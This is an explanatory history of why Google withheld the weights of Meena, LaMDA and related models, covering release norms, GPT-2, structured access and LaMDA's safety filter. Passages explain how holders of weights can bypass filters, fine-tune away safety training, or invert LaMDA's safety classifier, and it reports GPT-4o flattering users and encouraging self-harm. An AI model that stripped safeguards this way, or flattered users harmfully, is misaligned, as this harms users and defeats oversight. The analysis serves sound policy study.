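# Google's shift to withholding the weights of its largest language models, 2020 to 2023

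## What releasing a model's weights means, and what Google did before 2020

Between 2020 and 2023 Google built several of the largest language models of the time, including Meena, LaMDA, PaLM and PaLM 2. It described them in papers or let people use them through demonstrations and online services, but it never published their weights, the files outsiders would have needed to run the models on their own machines. Before 2020 it had usually published such files.

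A language model is a program that predicts text. Given the start of a sentence, it assigns a probability to each word that might come next. It can write a paragraph by repeatedly choosing one of the likely words and adding it to the text. Most language models are neural networks, which compute predictions through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are the model's parameters, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. During training, the network predicts a hidden word, and a training program compares the prediction with the real word and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The weights are the parameters' values after training.

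According to Toby Shevlane's Oxford thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, researchers who share a model upload code that defines the network's structure and a very long list of numbers, which are the weights. A saved file of the weights is called a checkpoint, so releasing a checkpoint means releasing the weights. At two bytes per number, a common format, a model with 11 billion parameters takes up about 22 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. A model has open weights if the public can download that file. People often call such models "open source", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* avoids the term for most of them because their developers withhold the training code and data.

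### What a holder of the weights can do

The main alternative to releasing the weights is an API (application programming interface). The model stays on its owner's servers, and outsiders send it text and receive text back. This may be enough for someone who only wants a question answered, but it limits anyone who wants to study or change the model.

A person who has a model's weights can run it offline, on a computer of their choosing, without the model's owner seeing what they type. This matters to anyone with sensitive data. But publishing the weights doesn't let everyone run the model, because ordinary personal computers are unlikely to handle the largest ones, as Solaiman (2023) points out in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*.

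A holder can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as legal drafts or text in a language the original developers neglected. Some companies sell fine-tuning through an API, but then the owner can vet the job and refuse it. Researchers with the weights can follow the model's calculations step by step and test which parts of the network produce which behaviour, while API users see only the output.

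The safety argument for withholding weights begins with filters. A company that runs a chatbot often checks the model's answers before the user sees them and blocks the bad ones. The filter is a separate program, so anyone who holds the weights can run the model without it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call this trivial in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Good behaviour trained into the weights is harder to remove, but further fine-tuning can undo it.

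In 2019, Microsoft researchers published a chatbot model called DialoGPT but withheld the code that produces text from it, because they worried that its replies were often offensive. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, uses the case to show why this compromise fails. Nobody can use the model without the missing code, and users who found a substitute online had the full chatbot, including its offensive replies.

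Finally, anyone who downloads a model's weights can keep them permanently. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. After an April update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI runs on its own servers, outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the previous version. It could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b this way, because it had published the weights and people were downloading them more than three million times a month. A hosting site can delete its own copy, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts that as a real barrier to casual misuse, but nobody can delete the copies already on other people's disks. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) lists this loss of control among the properties that set open models apart, along with the developer's inability to monitor how people use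 them.

### The steps of access

A developer has several options between keeping a model secret and letting the public download it. Solaiman sorts the full range into six levels, from fully closed to fully open, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a similar scale of seven. A slightly different division suits Google's history, because the company often used staff testing and invitation-only demonstrations.

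| Step | What people outside the company get | Can the owner take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Paper only | A description of the model and its test results | The description stays public, but it gives no use of the model |
| Staff testing | Nothing; employees try the model internally | Yes |
| Invited demo | Conversations with the model through the owner's app or website, within set limits | Yes |
| API | Use of the model from their own software, sometimes with fine-tuning on the owner's servers | Yes |
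| Weights on request | The file itself, once the owner has approved them | Only by agreement; recipients can pass the file on |
| Public weights | The file itself, for anyone | No |

The fifth step is less secure than it looks. Solaiman notes that researchers share material within their own circles, and that a company cannot fully monitor where a file goes after it leaves the company. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, planned to let people use the model on its servers first and publish the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

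Companies do not have to take these steps in order. The table covers three decisions that people easily confuse: whether to publish a paper, whether to let outsiders use the model, and whether to hand over the weights. A reason that decides one may matter little for the others. For example, a company might not offer a public demo because it fears its chatbot will embarrass it, but that fear does not explain refusing the weights to a university lab that promises to keep them private.

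### BERT, T5 and what researchers came to expect

In November 2018 Google published BERT, a language model that learns by filling in blanked-out words and can take account of the words on both sides of the gap. Devlin and Chang (2018), in *Open Sourcing BERT*, announced the release of the code, including the code for training from scratch, together with several trained models. They wrote that "anyone in the world" could now train a state-of-the-art question-answering system, in about 30 minutes on one of Google's Cloud TPUs or in a few hours on a single graphics processor. The speed came from the division of labour. Google had done the expensive general training, and everyone else needed only the cheap fine-tuning at the end. (The post also promoted the Cloud TPU, a chip that Google rents out by the hour, so giving BERT away was not necessarily bad for business.)

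T5 followed in October 2019. It treats every language task, from translation to classification, as turning one piece of text into another. The page for its code library on PyPI, a public index of Python software, describes the trained models as "released alongside the publication". They included the largest version, which had 11 billion parameters, roughly thirty times as many as BERT, and had set records on several standard tests. Roberts and Raffel (2020), in *Exploring Transfer Learning with T5*, said the release was meant to let others extend and reproduce the results. Google also made the training text available, a cleaned collection of web pages called C4.

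Releases like these reinforced an already strong expectation that researchers would share their work. Shevlane, who interviewed members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021, describes an informal rule, alongside the formal system of conference papers, that researchers put their code online so that others can check and build on the work. Reviewers look kindly on papers that link to their code. When training takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars, readers cannot repeat the experiment with code alone, so researchers "are generally expected to open source the model" too. By that logic, the scientific case for releasing weights grows stronger as models get bigger. But nothing enforced the rule, and companies did not always follow it even then. Google's researchers, for example, wrote papers using a large in-house collection of labelled images that the company did not share.

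### GPT-2 and the argument over withholding

OpenAI, then a much smaller organisation than Google's research arm, made the first prominent break with the norm. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had learned to predict the next word from 40 gigabytes of web text. GPT-2 could continue a prompt for several paragraphs and stay more or less coherent. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the weights were withheld because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", and listed misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and spam. OpenAI also withheld the training code and the dataset. It released a paper and a small version of the model, only 8% of the full size according to MIT Technology Review (2019). Shevlane knows of no earlier attempt to use risk as a reason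 to change how AI researchers share their work.

OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other groups could reproduce the model. In May it replaced the refusal with what it called staged release, in which it would publish successively larger versions and watch what people did with each before releasing the next. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month and one with 774 million in August, while giving selected partners the largest models to study. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It published the full model on 5 November 2019, as Synced (2019) reported.

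Some evidence emerged over the nine months, but not enough to settle the dispute. Researchers at Cornell had people rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and the version already public scored 6.72, and this small gain made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. A centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of actual misuse, but conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. The lack of strong evidence is about equally consistent with the precaution having worked and with the danger having been exaggerated.

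In October 2019, Google was the more open of the two companies. It had already published T5 by the time OpenAI released the full 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, a model one-seventh the size. That makes OpenAI's caution look even odder, but parameter counts are a poor guide to risk here. T5's training was closer to filling in blanks than to writing at length, and Roberts and Raffel themselves named GPT-2 as the kind of model that excels at realistic text.

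The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected within weeks of the February announcement. It criticized OpenAI for giving journalists access but not independent researchers, and for offering a list of bullet points instead of a proper risk assessment, though it did not insist that OpenAI should have published everything. EFF also rejected OpenAI's description of its approach as "responsible disclosure". In computer security, the phrase means keeping a flaw quiet until the vendor has fixed it, but fake news has no vendor and no fix to wait for. EFF also complained that OpenAI had no plan for a final release, which the staged schedule later addressed. Its worry about the effect on other labs has held up better. EFF argued that private labs already had reasons to withhold their work, and that the field's open culture was one of the few pressures on them to publish.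 If a respected lab broke with that culture, large companies might conclude that they could do the same. EFF asked OpenAI to at least give academics the full model.

Solaiman's review of releases from 2018 to 2022 found that closed and limited access to language models became more common after GPT-2, especially for large models from large companies. The timing fits EFF's prediction but does not show that GPT-2 was the cause, because the models were also becoming more expensive and more useful in those years.

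Shevlane draws a different lesson from the episode in *Structured Access*. He argues that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use, and that a developer can offer the tool while keeping the information. Under what he calls structured access, outsiders use the model under the developer's controls, without getting enough of it to build a modified version. The controls can cover who uses the model and for what, and the developer can tighten them later. GPT-2's release was not structured access in this sense, because OpenAI only chose which information to disclose and could not recall a version once it was published. Shevlane's early example is GPT-3, the much larger successor of 2020, which OpenAI offered through an API with rules on use and monitoring of users. He grants that OpenAI had commercial motives as well as safety ones, and he takes seriously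 the criticism that such arrangements concentrate power in the developer. He responds that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access. An API does not bring that about on its own, and it lets a company charge for every query as well as stop abuse.

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, after employees had pressed it to drop Project Maven, a military contract for analysing drone footage, according to Digital Trends. Google committed to proceeding where likely benefits "substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides", limiting harmful or abusive applications, and sharing AI knowledge responsibly, including by publishing research. It later cited these principles when refusing to release models, but they contain no rule about weights, and Google released both BERT and T5 while they were in force.

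## Meena (2020): the chatbot whose checkpoint was never published

On 28 January 2020, three months after publishing T5, Google announced a chatbot called Meena. Its researchers wrote a paper about the model and put some of its conversations online. They did not let the public talk to it or release the weights, though they said they might release the weights later.

### How Meena produced a reply

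Meena was an open-domain chatbot, built to talk about anything, whereas an assistant such as Siri handled a set range of tasks. Several earlier open-domain chatbots combined hand-written rules with databases of replies. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong et al., 2020) tested whether a single large neural network could do better.

Google's researchers gave Meena 2.6 billion parameters and trained it on 341 gigabytes of text, about 40 billion words, from what they called public domain social media conversations. Each training example was a message and up to seven messages before it, and the network learned to predict the last message word by word. Before training, the researchers removed messages that contained web links, appeared more than 100 times, or triggered a commercial classifier for potentially offensive text. Training took 30 days on 2,048 cores of Google's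 TPU chips.

Meena answered each message by drawing 20 complete replies at random, with likelier words coming up more often, and using the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. The random draw gave variety, and the ranking removed much of the nonsense. When the researchers instead searched directly for the most probable replies to "Why do you like the ocean?", they got ten variations on a few sentences, such as "I don't like the ocean, I love it." Drawing 20 replies instead of one raised Meena's score on the researchers' own measure of quality by about ten percentage points, but drawing 400 made the replies less sensible.

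### The Sensibleness and Specificity Average

The researchers called that measure the Sensibleness and Specificity Average, or SSA. Crowd workers, who do small tasks online for pay, read each reply and decide whether it makes sense in the conversation. A reply that is confusing, illogical or factually wrong fails. If it passes, they decide whether it is specific to what came before. "That's nice" makes sense as an answer to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific because it would fit dozens of other remarks. An answer about Roger Federer would be specific. The SSA is the average of the percentage of replies that make sense and the percentage that are specific.

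The question about specificity keeps a chatbot from scoring well by giving dull replies. Adiwardana and colleagues illustrated this with a trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Workers judged 70% of its replies sensible but none specific, so its SSA was 35%. Microsoft's DialoGPT had fewer sensible replies, at 62%, but a higher SSA of 51%.

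Those figures come from a fixed set of 1,477 conversation openings. For the main results, people chatted freely with each bot in at least 100 conversations of 14 turns or more. Google staff who talked to one another scored 86%, because 97% of their remarks made sense but only 75% were specific. The base version of Meena scored 72%. Drawing each word at random from only the 40 most likely added two points, and discarding candidate replies that repeated an earlier turn added five more, bringing the full version to 79%. Mitsuku and Cleverbot, the best of the other chatbots, each scored 56%.

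SSA closely tracked how well each version of Meena predicted the next word in conversations it had not seen. Adiwardana and colleagues suggested that better prediction might be enough to reach the human score. This was an argument for building a larger model, and the project continued as LaMDA.

SSA has some obvious gaps. It does not measure safety, since an insult can be both sensible and specific, and Adiwardana and colleagues acknowledged that it leaves out qualities such as empathy. There was also a problem for anyone who wanted to check the scores. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, the paper on Facebook's rival chatbot BlenderBot, pointed out that Google had not released the model, the fixed test set or the exact wording of the questions. They added that the people chatting knew which bot they had, since some of them typed "Hi Meena!",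 and that these people were Google employees. (Adiwardana and colleagues describe them as crowd workers.)

### What Google said about the checkpoint

When Google announced Meena in January 2020, it treated releasing a demo and releasing the weights as separate decisions. In *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote that Google was not releasing a demo for the time being because of the challenges of safety and bias. They added that Google was still evaluating the risks and benefits of releasing the checkpoint, and "may choose to make it available in the coming months" to help research. Google gave no reason for withholding the weights because it had not yet decided to withhold them.

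This order makes more sense if Google was worried about an offensive reply appearing under its own name. It would be odd if the main worry was what outsiders might do with Meena, because Google could have controlled a demo much more easily than published weights. MIT Technology Review's *Google says its new chatbot Meena is the best in the world* mentions Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which began posting racist and misogynistic messages on Twitter within hours of its release in 2016.

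Alan Nichol, co-founder of the chatbot company Rasa, interpreted the announcement similarly in VentureBeat that week. He noted that Google might still release the model, as Microsoft had done with DialoGPT, and concluded that Google did not want an online demo tied to its brand. Nichol thought Meena might one day compete with his product but urged Google to publish both the model and the training data. He expected dozens of papers to follow if it did, as they had after BERT.

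Google never released the checkpoint. In April 2020, Roller and colleagues had to judge Meena from its published conversations because they could not get the model. *A Roadmap for Big Model* (2022), a survey of the field, called it a big drawback that Google had not published Meena's code and that no research group could reproduce the results. In November 2022, *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?* still could not include Meena in a live test and used BlenderBot instead.

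Google did release a folder of conversations on the code-sharing site GitHub, with chats between people and Meena, chats from the other bots, and chats between pairs of people. According to Roller and colleagues, the folder was incomplete because Google had removed some toxic conversations. The software library Google used to train Meena was already public, so another lab could have tried to rebuild the model from the paper, but it would have needed its own collection of conversations and a great deal of computing power.

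### The limited release that Google refused

In March 2023, Miles Kruppa and Sam Schechner reported in The Wall Street Journal that the Meena team had wanted to release the chatbot, even if only in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Google's leadership, they wrote, rejected the proposal on the grounds that Meena did not meet the company's AI Principles on safety and fairness. Their source was Gaurav Nemade, a former Google product manager who had worked on the chatbot until 2020. A Google spokesman told them that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that the company had barred wider releases "for various reasons over the years". The story is also available from Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*.

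Nemade was close to the project and let the reporters use his name, so his account should be taken seriously. But he is one former employee recalling a decision about three years old. The story also does not make clear what the team proposed. Following OpenAI's example with GPT-2 could have meant giving Meena's weights to a few university labs, but a limited release could also have meant a supervised demo. If the team asked to share the weights, the refusal was probably the outcome of the evaluation announced in January, but if it asked only for a demo, Google's reason for withholding the checkpoint is still unknown.

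Noam Shazeer, who joined the project and later left to co-found a chatbot company, put more emphasis on reputation. In *Universally Accessible Intelligence*, an interview on the website of a16z, one of his investors, he said that large companies faced "too much brand risk" to launch anything fun. By then he had a competing product to promote. He was also talking about launching products, so his remark helps explain why Google released no demo more than why it withheld the weights.

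### Why Google might have kept the weights

Size can't have been the reason Google withheld Meena's weights. At two bytes per parameter, they take up about 5.2 gigabytes, and Google had just published a version of T5 with four times as many parameters. Meena would have been slow on ordinary computers, and Nichol doubted that typical hardware could produce a reply in under five seconds, but this was a minor obstacle for a research lab. According to Roller and colleagues' download page for BlenderBot, their 2.7-billion-parameter version, almost exactly Meena's size, runs on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory.

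There is better evidence that Google withheld the weights for safety. When Adiwardana and colleagues collected conversations with the full version of Meena, they used an additional classifier to remove potentially sensitive or toxic candidate replies. Without this filter, anyone with the weights would have had a ruder chatbot than the one in Google's published conversations. Outsiders can't tell how much ruder, because the researchers did not report how often the classifier rejected a reply. The toxic conversations that Google held back suggest that the filter missed some replies, although the offensive lines may have come from testers.

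Google may also have worried that Meena had memorised personal messages. Neither the announcement nor Nemade mentioned this, so it is only an inference from how the researchers trained the model. By the end of training, the network had gone through its entire dataset 164 times. The researchers also found that a model of this size could overfit, meaning that its predictions kept improving on the training text while they got worse on new text. They responded with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The more often a model sees a passage, the more likely it is to be able to reproduce it word for word, and these passages were real people's messages. With the weights, someone could have run millions of prompts in search of names and addresses without Google knowing.

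It is hard to say how serious this risk was. The weights were about 1.5% of the size of the training text, so Meena could have stored only a small part of it verbatim. Models memorise repeated text most easily, and the researchers had removed the most frequently repeated messages. They also searched the training data for one of Meena's jokes, in which cows go to Harvard and horses go to "Hayvard", and did not find it, but one joke is a very small sample. Nichol had asked that week whether Meena had merely memorised suitable replies, though he was questioning its ability to converse and did not mention privacy.

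The rights to the training text could have been another obstacle. Adiwardana and colleagues did not name the site it came from, and Nichol guessed Reddit. "Public domain" here probably means that anyone could read the messages, since people who post on social media normally keep the copyright in what they write. Training data did affect at least one later decision at Google. On Hugging Face, a site that hosts model files, someone asked for the larger models from a paper on the Griffin design. The reply in Google's repository was that the company could not release weights trained on the MassiveText collection because it contained a books dataset. Google said nothing like this about Meena.

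### BlenderBot, a similar chatbot with public weights

On 29 April 2020, three months after Google's announcement, Facebook published BlenderBot. Roller and colleagues released the weights in three sizes, with 90 million, 2.7 billion and 9.4 billion parameters, along with the code for fine-tuning and testing them. They roughly copied the design of the 2.7-billion-parameter version from the description of Meena in Google's paper. Their main addition was a second round of training on smaller sets of conversations in which crowd workers had shown personality, knowledge and empathy.

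Facebook's researchers showed people one conversation with each chatbot and asked which speaker they would rather talk to for a long time, and which sounded more human. Facebook AI's *A state-of-the-art open source chatbot* (2020) gave BlenderBot's size as 9.4 billion parameters and reported that 75% of people chose it over Meena on the first question and 67% on the second. Kahn (2020), in *Facebook creates the most ‘human’ chatbot yet*, repeated both percentages. In the BlenderBot paper, however, the 75% belongs to the 2.7-billion-parameter version, and neither of the two largest versions scored 67% for sounding human.

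| BlenderBot version | Preferred to Meena for a long conversation | Judged more human than Meena |
|---|---|---|
| 9.4 billion parameters | 67% | 66% |
| 2.7 billion parameters | 75% | 65% |
| 2.7 billion parameters, no minimum reply length | 50% | 46% |
| 90 million parameters | 61% | 59% |

*LEGOEval* (2021) repeated the test of the 2.7-billion-parameter version with 114 judgements and got similar results, 72% and 68%. But much of BlenderBot's lead seems to have come from the length of its replies. BlenderBot's replies had to be at least 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) long and averaged about 21, compared with about 10 for Meena. Without the minimum, the same model tied with Meena on the first question and did slightly worse on the second, though that difference was not statistically significant.

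The natural next experiment was to give Meena the same minimum length, but only Google could run it. Everyone else had about 100 finished conversations, with some of the worst missing. Roller and colleagues gave this kind of problem as a reason for publishing their own weights. They argued that results from human judges depend heavily on how researchers set up the test, so releasing a model is the most reliable way to let others find out what it can do.

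Emily Dinan, one of the researchers behind BlenderBot, told Kahn that the team was well aware it might have learned racist or sexist language from Reddit, the source of most of its training text. The team tested the smallest version with an automatic classifier, which flagged 17.8% of its replies to Reddit threads as unsafe after the first round of training, compared with 18.5% of replies written by people. The second round of training lowered the model's figure to 9.5%. The researchers included a safety filter in the program for chatting to the model, but stated on the download page that they had "not mitigated all safety issues". They argued that publishing the model would help other researchers fix the remaining issues.

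Facebook had no immediate plans to turn BlenderBot into a product, Kahn reported, so it could present the bot's failures as research findings. It also took less risk with memorised text. Judging by the batch sizes and step counts in the paper, the 2.7-billion-parameter version went through its Reddit data fewer than two times, compared with Meena's 164 passes. Google therefore had a possible privacy reason for withholding Meena that applied much less to BlenderBot. It had less reason to withhold Meena to prevent abuse, because from the end of April anyone who wanted an offensive chatbot of that size could download Facebook's.

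## LaMDA (2021 to 2023): shown on stage, tested by invitation, kept in-house

After Google rejected a limited release of Meena, the team kept working on the chatbot and renamed it LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. Google did not publish the weights of any version, but over the next three years it showed the public a recorded demonstration, published a paper, let invited users try the model in a phone app, and launched Bard, a chatbot that ran on a small version of LaMDA.

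*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes versions of the model with 2 billion, 8 billion and 137 billion parameters, the largest about 50 times Meena's size. Google trained them on 1.56 trillion words of text, half of it conversation from public forums and the rest mostly web pages, Wikipedia and programming sites. Training the largest version took 57.7 days on 1,024 of Google's TPU chips and slightly more computation than OpenAI had used for GPT-3.

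The risk of memorisation is one possible reason for keeping the weights private, and LaMDA's larger dataset weakens it. Meena trained on its entire text 164 times, so it may have memorised some people's messages. The batch size and step count in the LaMDA paper suggest that the largest model trained on less than a third of its text, so it processed most passages once or not at all. It could still have memorised passages that appear on many websites, and larger models memorise more easily.

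### How LaMDA graded its own replies

Google's researchers said little about Meena's safety filter, but they described LaMDA's in detail. They began by writing rules, based on the company's AI Principles, for what a reply should never contain. The rules cover slurs, conspiracy theories, instructions for violence, medical claims, investment advice and positions for or against a political candidate.

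Google employees and paid crowdworkers then held about 8,000 conversations with LaMDA. They chatted naturally, raised sensitive topics, or deliberately tried to make the model break the rules. Google warned them that this version was running without safety filters. Three other crowdworkers checked each reply against the rules, and it counted as safe only if at least two of them cleared it on every rule. They judged 6,538 of the 48,348 replies (13.5%) unsafe.

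Next, the researchers trained LaMDA to predict these judgements. Each training example contained a conversation, a reply, the name of a quality such as "unsafe", and a rating of 0 or 1, and the model learned to fill in the rating. This is still next-word prediction, so a single network could both write replies and grade them. The researchers used labels from another 6,400 conversations to teach it to predict whether people would find a reply sensible, specific and interesting. The first two qualities come from the measure Google had devised for Meena. An interesting reply is witty, insightful or likely to arouse curiosity.

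When a user sends a message, the system goes through four steps:

1. The model writes several candidate replies.
2. For each candidate, it estimates the probability that crowdworkers would call the reply safe, sensible, specific and interesting.
3. The program discards every candidate whose safety estimate falls below a threshold.
4. It scores the remaining candidates as 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting) and sends the one with the highest score.

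Because sensibleness counts three times, a drop of 0.1 in that estimate costs a reply as much as a drop of 0.3 in specificity.

The following example is invented, including the replies, the probabilities and the safety threshold of 0.80. "LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications" does not give the real threshold. A user writes, "My back hurts from moving house."

| Invented reply | P(safe) | P(sensible) | P(specific) | P(interesting) | Score |
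|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take a handful of your neighbour's painkillers and you'll be lifting sofas by lunchtime." | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 4.20 |
| "That's too bad." | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 3.10 |
| "Ouch. Did you carry the sofa up the stairs yourself?" | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 3.90 |

The program discards the reply about painkillers because 0.15 is below the threshold. It then sends the question about the sofa, which scores 3.90, compared with 3.10 for "That's too bad". Without the third step, the user would get the advice about painkillers, because the scoring formula doesn't include safety.

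### What the tests showed

Thoppilan and colleagues tested safety on 1,458 turns held back from the conversations in which people tried to provoke the model. The table gives the percentage of safe replies before and after fine-tuning. The figures after fine-tuning include the effect of the filter.

| Model size | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning, with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 84.8% | 93.8% |
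| 8 billion parameters | 87.5% | 93.5% |
| 137 billion parameters | 88.0% | 95.2% |

Making LaMDA nearly 70 times larger raised its safety score by only 3.2 points, while fine-tuning and filtering raised the smallest model's score by 9 points. With fine-tuning and filtering, the smallest model scored higher on safety than the largest model did without them. Thoppilan and colleagues had expected size alone to do little, because the first stage of training only teaches a model to predict text like that in its training data, which contains both safe and unsafe examples.

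Fine-tuning made a large difference in some of the published examples. Asked which essential oils to use for a kidney infection, the model replied "Uranium" before fine-tuning and told the user to see a doctor afterward. But a score of 95.2% still means about 70 unsafe replies on the test, and crowdworkers who wrote their own replies did better. In *LaMDA*, the blog post that announced the paper, Cheng and Thoppilan (2022) called the safety measure "very early work".

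To address factual errors, the researchers separately trained LaMDA to draft a reply, send queries to a search system, a calculator or a translator, and then revise the draft using the results. With these tools, 73.2% of the largest model's replies containing factual claims could be attributed to known sources, compared with 57.9% before fine-tuning. A claim that matches a source can still be wrong, however. In one published conversation, LaMDA correctly told a user that the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin had never landed on the moon, but a few replies later it said that he had brought back moon rocks.

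Thoppilan and colleagues also warned about failures that their tests were likely to miss. Most of the people trying to provoke LaMDA found common problems rather than rare ones, and a rare bad reply could have severe consequences. The researchers worried, too, that someone could use a model like LaMDA to imitate a particular person's way of talking and so spread misinformation or damage that person's reputation.

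### Which protections a holder of the weights could remove

If Google had published LaMDA's weights, anyone running the model could have left out the step that discards unsafe candidate replies, because the program that runs the model carries out that step. The weights would still have included the ability to recognise unsafe replies, so a malicious user could even have kept only those that LaMDA rated least safe.

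Other protections were part of the model itself. The researchers used LaMDA's own ratings to select 800,000 turns of safe, good-quality conversation from 2.5 million in the original training text, then fine-tuned the model on them. This improved the candidate replies before any filter checked them. A person with the weights would have had to retrain the model to undo this, but that would have taken little computing power compared with the original training. Google's entire fine-tuning of the largest model took 36 hours on 64 chips, about one six-hundredth of the chip time used for the original training.

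The low cost of fine-tuning is another argument for releasing the weights. Outside researchers could not have afforded to train LaMDA from scratch, but some could have afforded to fine-tune the finished model to test better safety training, just as they had adapted BERT. Cheng and Thoppilan mention that researchers across Google were already using the model to work on tasks such as writing programs and changing the style of a text.

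Thoppilan and colleagues report only the combined effect of filtering and fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much safety a user would have lost by skipping the filter. The unfiltered score probably lies between the original 88.0% and the final 95.2%. The filter would do little against impersonation, because the published safety rules do not forbid it and a message that imitates someone's boss can be polite. Google could have monitored this kind of abuse only if the model ran on its own servers.

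This is a reasonable safety argument for withholding the weights, but Thoppilan and colleagues do not make it. They describe the filter and the risks without discussing whether to release the model. They do report that Google promised the people who chatted with LaMDA not to release data from those conversations outside the company. That promise explains why the labelled conversations stayed private, but it did not cover the weights.

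LaMDA's size does not explain the decision to withhold its weights either, because Google also withheld a much smaller version. At two bytes per parameter, the largest version takes up about 274 gigabytes, far too much for an ordinary computer. The 2-billion-parameter version takes up only 4 gigabytes, less than Meena, and with fine-tuning and filtering it came within 1.4 points of the largest version's safety score.

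### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

While developing LaMDA, Google became involved in a public dispute over research on the dangers of such models. In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including racial bias. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication". According to Fortune (2020), he objected that it ignored too much relevant research, including work on reducing the problems it described. Gebru said the review process was opaque and irregular.

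Gebru and Google also disagreed about how she left. Gebru said Google fired her because she refused to retract the paper and complained about it in an email to colleagues. Dean said she had resigned. Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru* quotes his email, in which he wrote that she had set conditions for staying, including that Google name everyone consulted in the review. He said she had decided to leave if Google did not meet them, and that Google accepted her decision. Gebru replied that she had asked to negotiate a last date after her holiday, and MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that Google cut off her company email before she returned.

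MIT Technology Review reported that by 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees had signed a petition denouncing her dismissal. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, promised a review, according to The Hill's *Google CEO says company will review disputed dismissal of top AI researcher*. A later Wired investigation, quoted in Language Log's *Stochastic parrots*, could not establish who had decided to block the paper or why. Thoppilan and colleagues later cited the paper in their work on LaMDA.

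This dispute was about publishing a paper, not releasing weights, but it may have affected later decisions about access. Current and former employees told The Wall Street Journal, in the story Fox Business republished, that years of controversy had made executives wary of public AI demonstrations. The executives feared damage to Google's reputation and to search advertising, which brought in most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022.

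### What De Freitas and Shazeer asked for

Daniel De Freitas, who had started Meena as a side project, and his colleague Noam Shazeer wanted more people to use the chatbot. According to people who spoke to the Journal, they pushed Google to give outside researchers access to it. As early as 2020 they also looked for ways to build it into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used each month. Later they asked for a public demo.

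Executives turned the two researchers down several times, at least once because the chatbot did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. The Assistant team experimented with using LaMDA to answer questions, but Google did not turn the experiments into a public demo. Pichai personally asked the two researchers to stay and continue working on LaMDA, without promising to release it. They left in late 2021 and set up Character Technologies, whose software lets people chat with imitations of figures such as Socrates. The LaMDA paper, published a few months later, lists both men as authors and notes that they did the work while at Google.

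A Google spokesman told the Journal that De Freitas and Shazeer's work was interesting, but that there was a big gap between a research prototype and a reliable product that was safe for daily use. He added that Google had to be more thoughtful about releases than smaller companies. The Journal relied mainly on unnamed sources for its account of the refusals because De Freitas and Shazeer declined to be interviewed. Shazeer has elsewhere blamed the refusals on Google's concern for its brand.

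These requests were for access to LaMDA, not for publication of its weights. Google could have offered a public demo or added LaMDA to Assistant while keeping the model on its own servers. Fox Business's report leaves unclear whether access for outside researchers would have included the weights, as is also the case with the limited release proposed for Meena. The departures are good evidence that the two men were frustrated with how slowly Google let people use LaMDA, but they do not show that either wanted anyone to be able to download it.

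### From a recorded demonstration to AI Test Kitchen

The public first saw LaMDA in May 2021, when Pichai showed two recorded conversations at Google I/O, the company's annual developer conference. LaMDA answered questions as Pluto in one and as a paper aeroplane in the other. According to Fox Business, researchers had prepared the examples only days earlier, after a last-minute demonstration for Pichai. No Google product used LaMDA yet, but 9to5Google reported that the company planned to use it in Assistant, Search and its Workspace office software.

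Eli Collins and Zoubin Ghahramani, two senior figures at Google, wrote the company's announcement, according to BigDATAwire (2021). They warned in Google's *LaMDA* that even with carefully vetted training text, "the model itself can still be put to ill use". This could be a reason to keep the weights private, but they did not mention the weights. They noted that Google had open-sourced the Transformer, the network design behind LaMDA, in 2017, and that it published tools for analysing models and their training data. They did not say whether Google would also open-source LaMDA.

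At the next year's I/O, Pichai announced an improved version, LaMDA 2, and an app called AI Test Kitchen. Pichai (2022) said that thousands of Google employees had tested LaMDA and that their feedback had reduced inaccurate and offensive replies, but he warned that the model might still produce some. Google first planned to invite selected academics, researchers and policymakers to try the app, according to Quartz. In late August it let members of the public request access and began admitting small groups of users in the United States, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022).

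The app allowed only three kinds of conversation. Users could name a place and explore it in their imagination, give LaMDA a goal and get a list of smaller tasks, or talk about dogs. If they changed the subject from dogs, LaMDA would try to bring the conversation back. Users could rate replies as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue, and Google used the ratings to improve its products.

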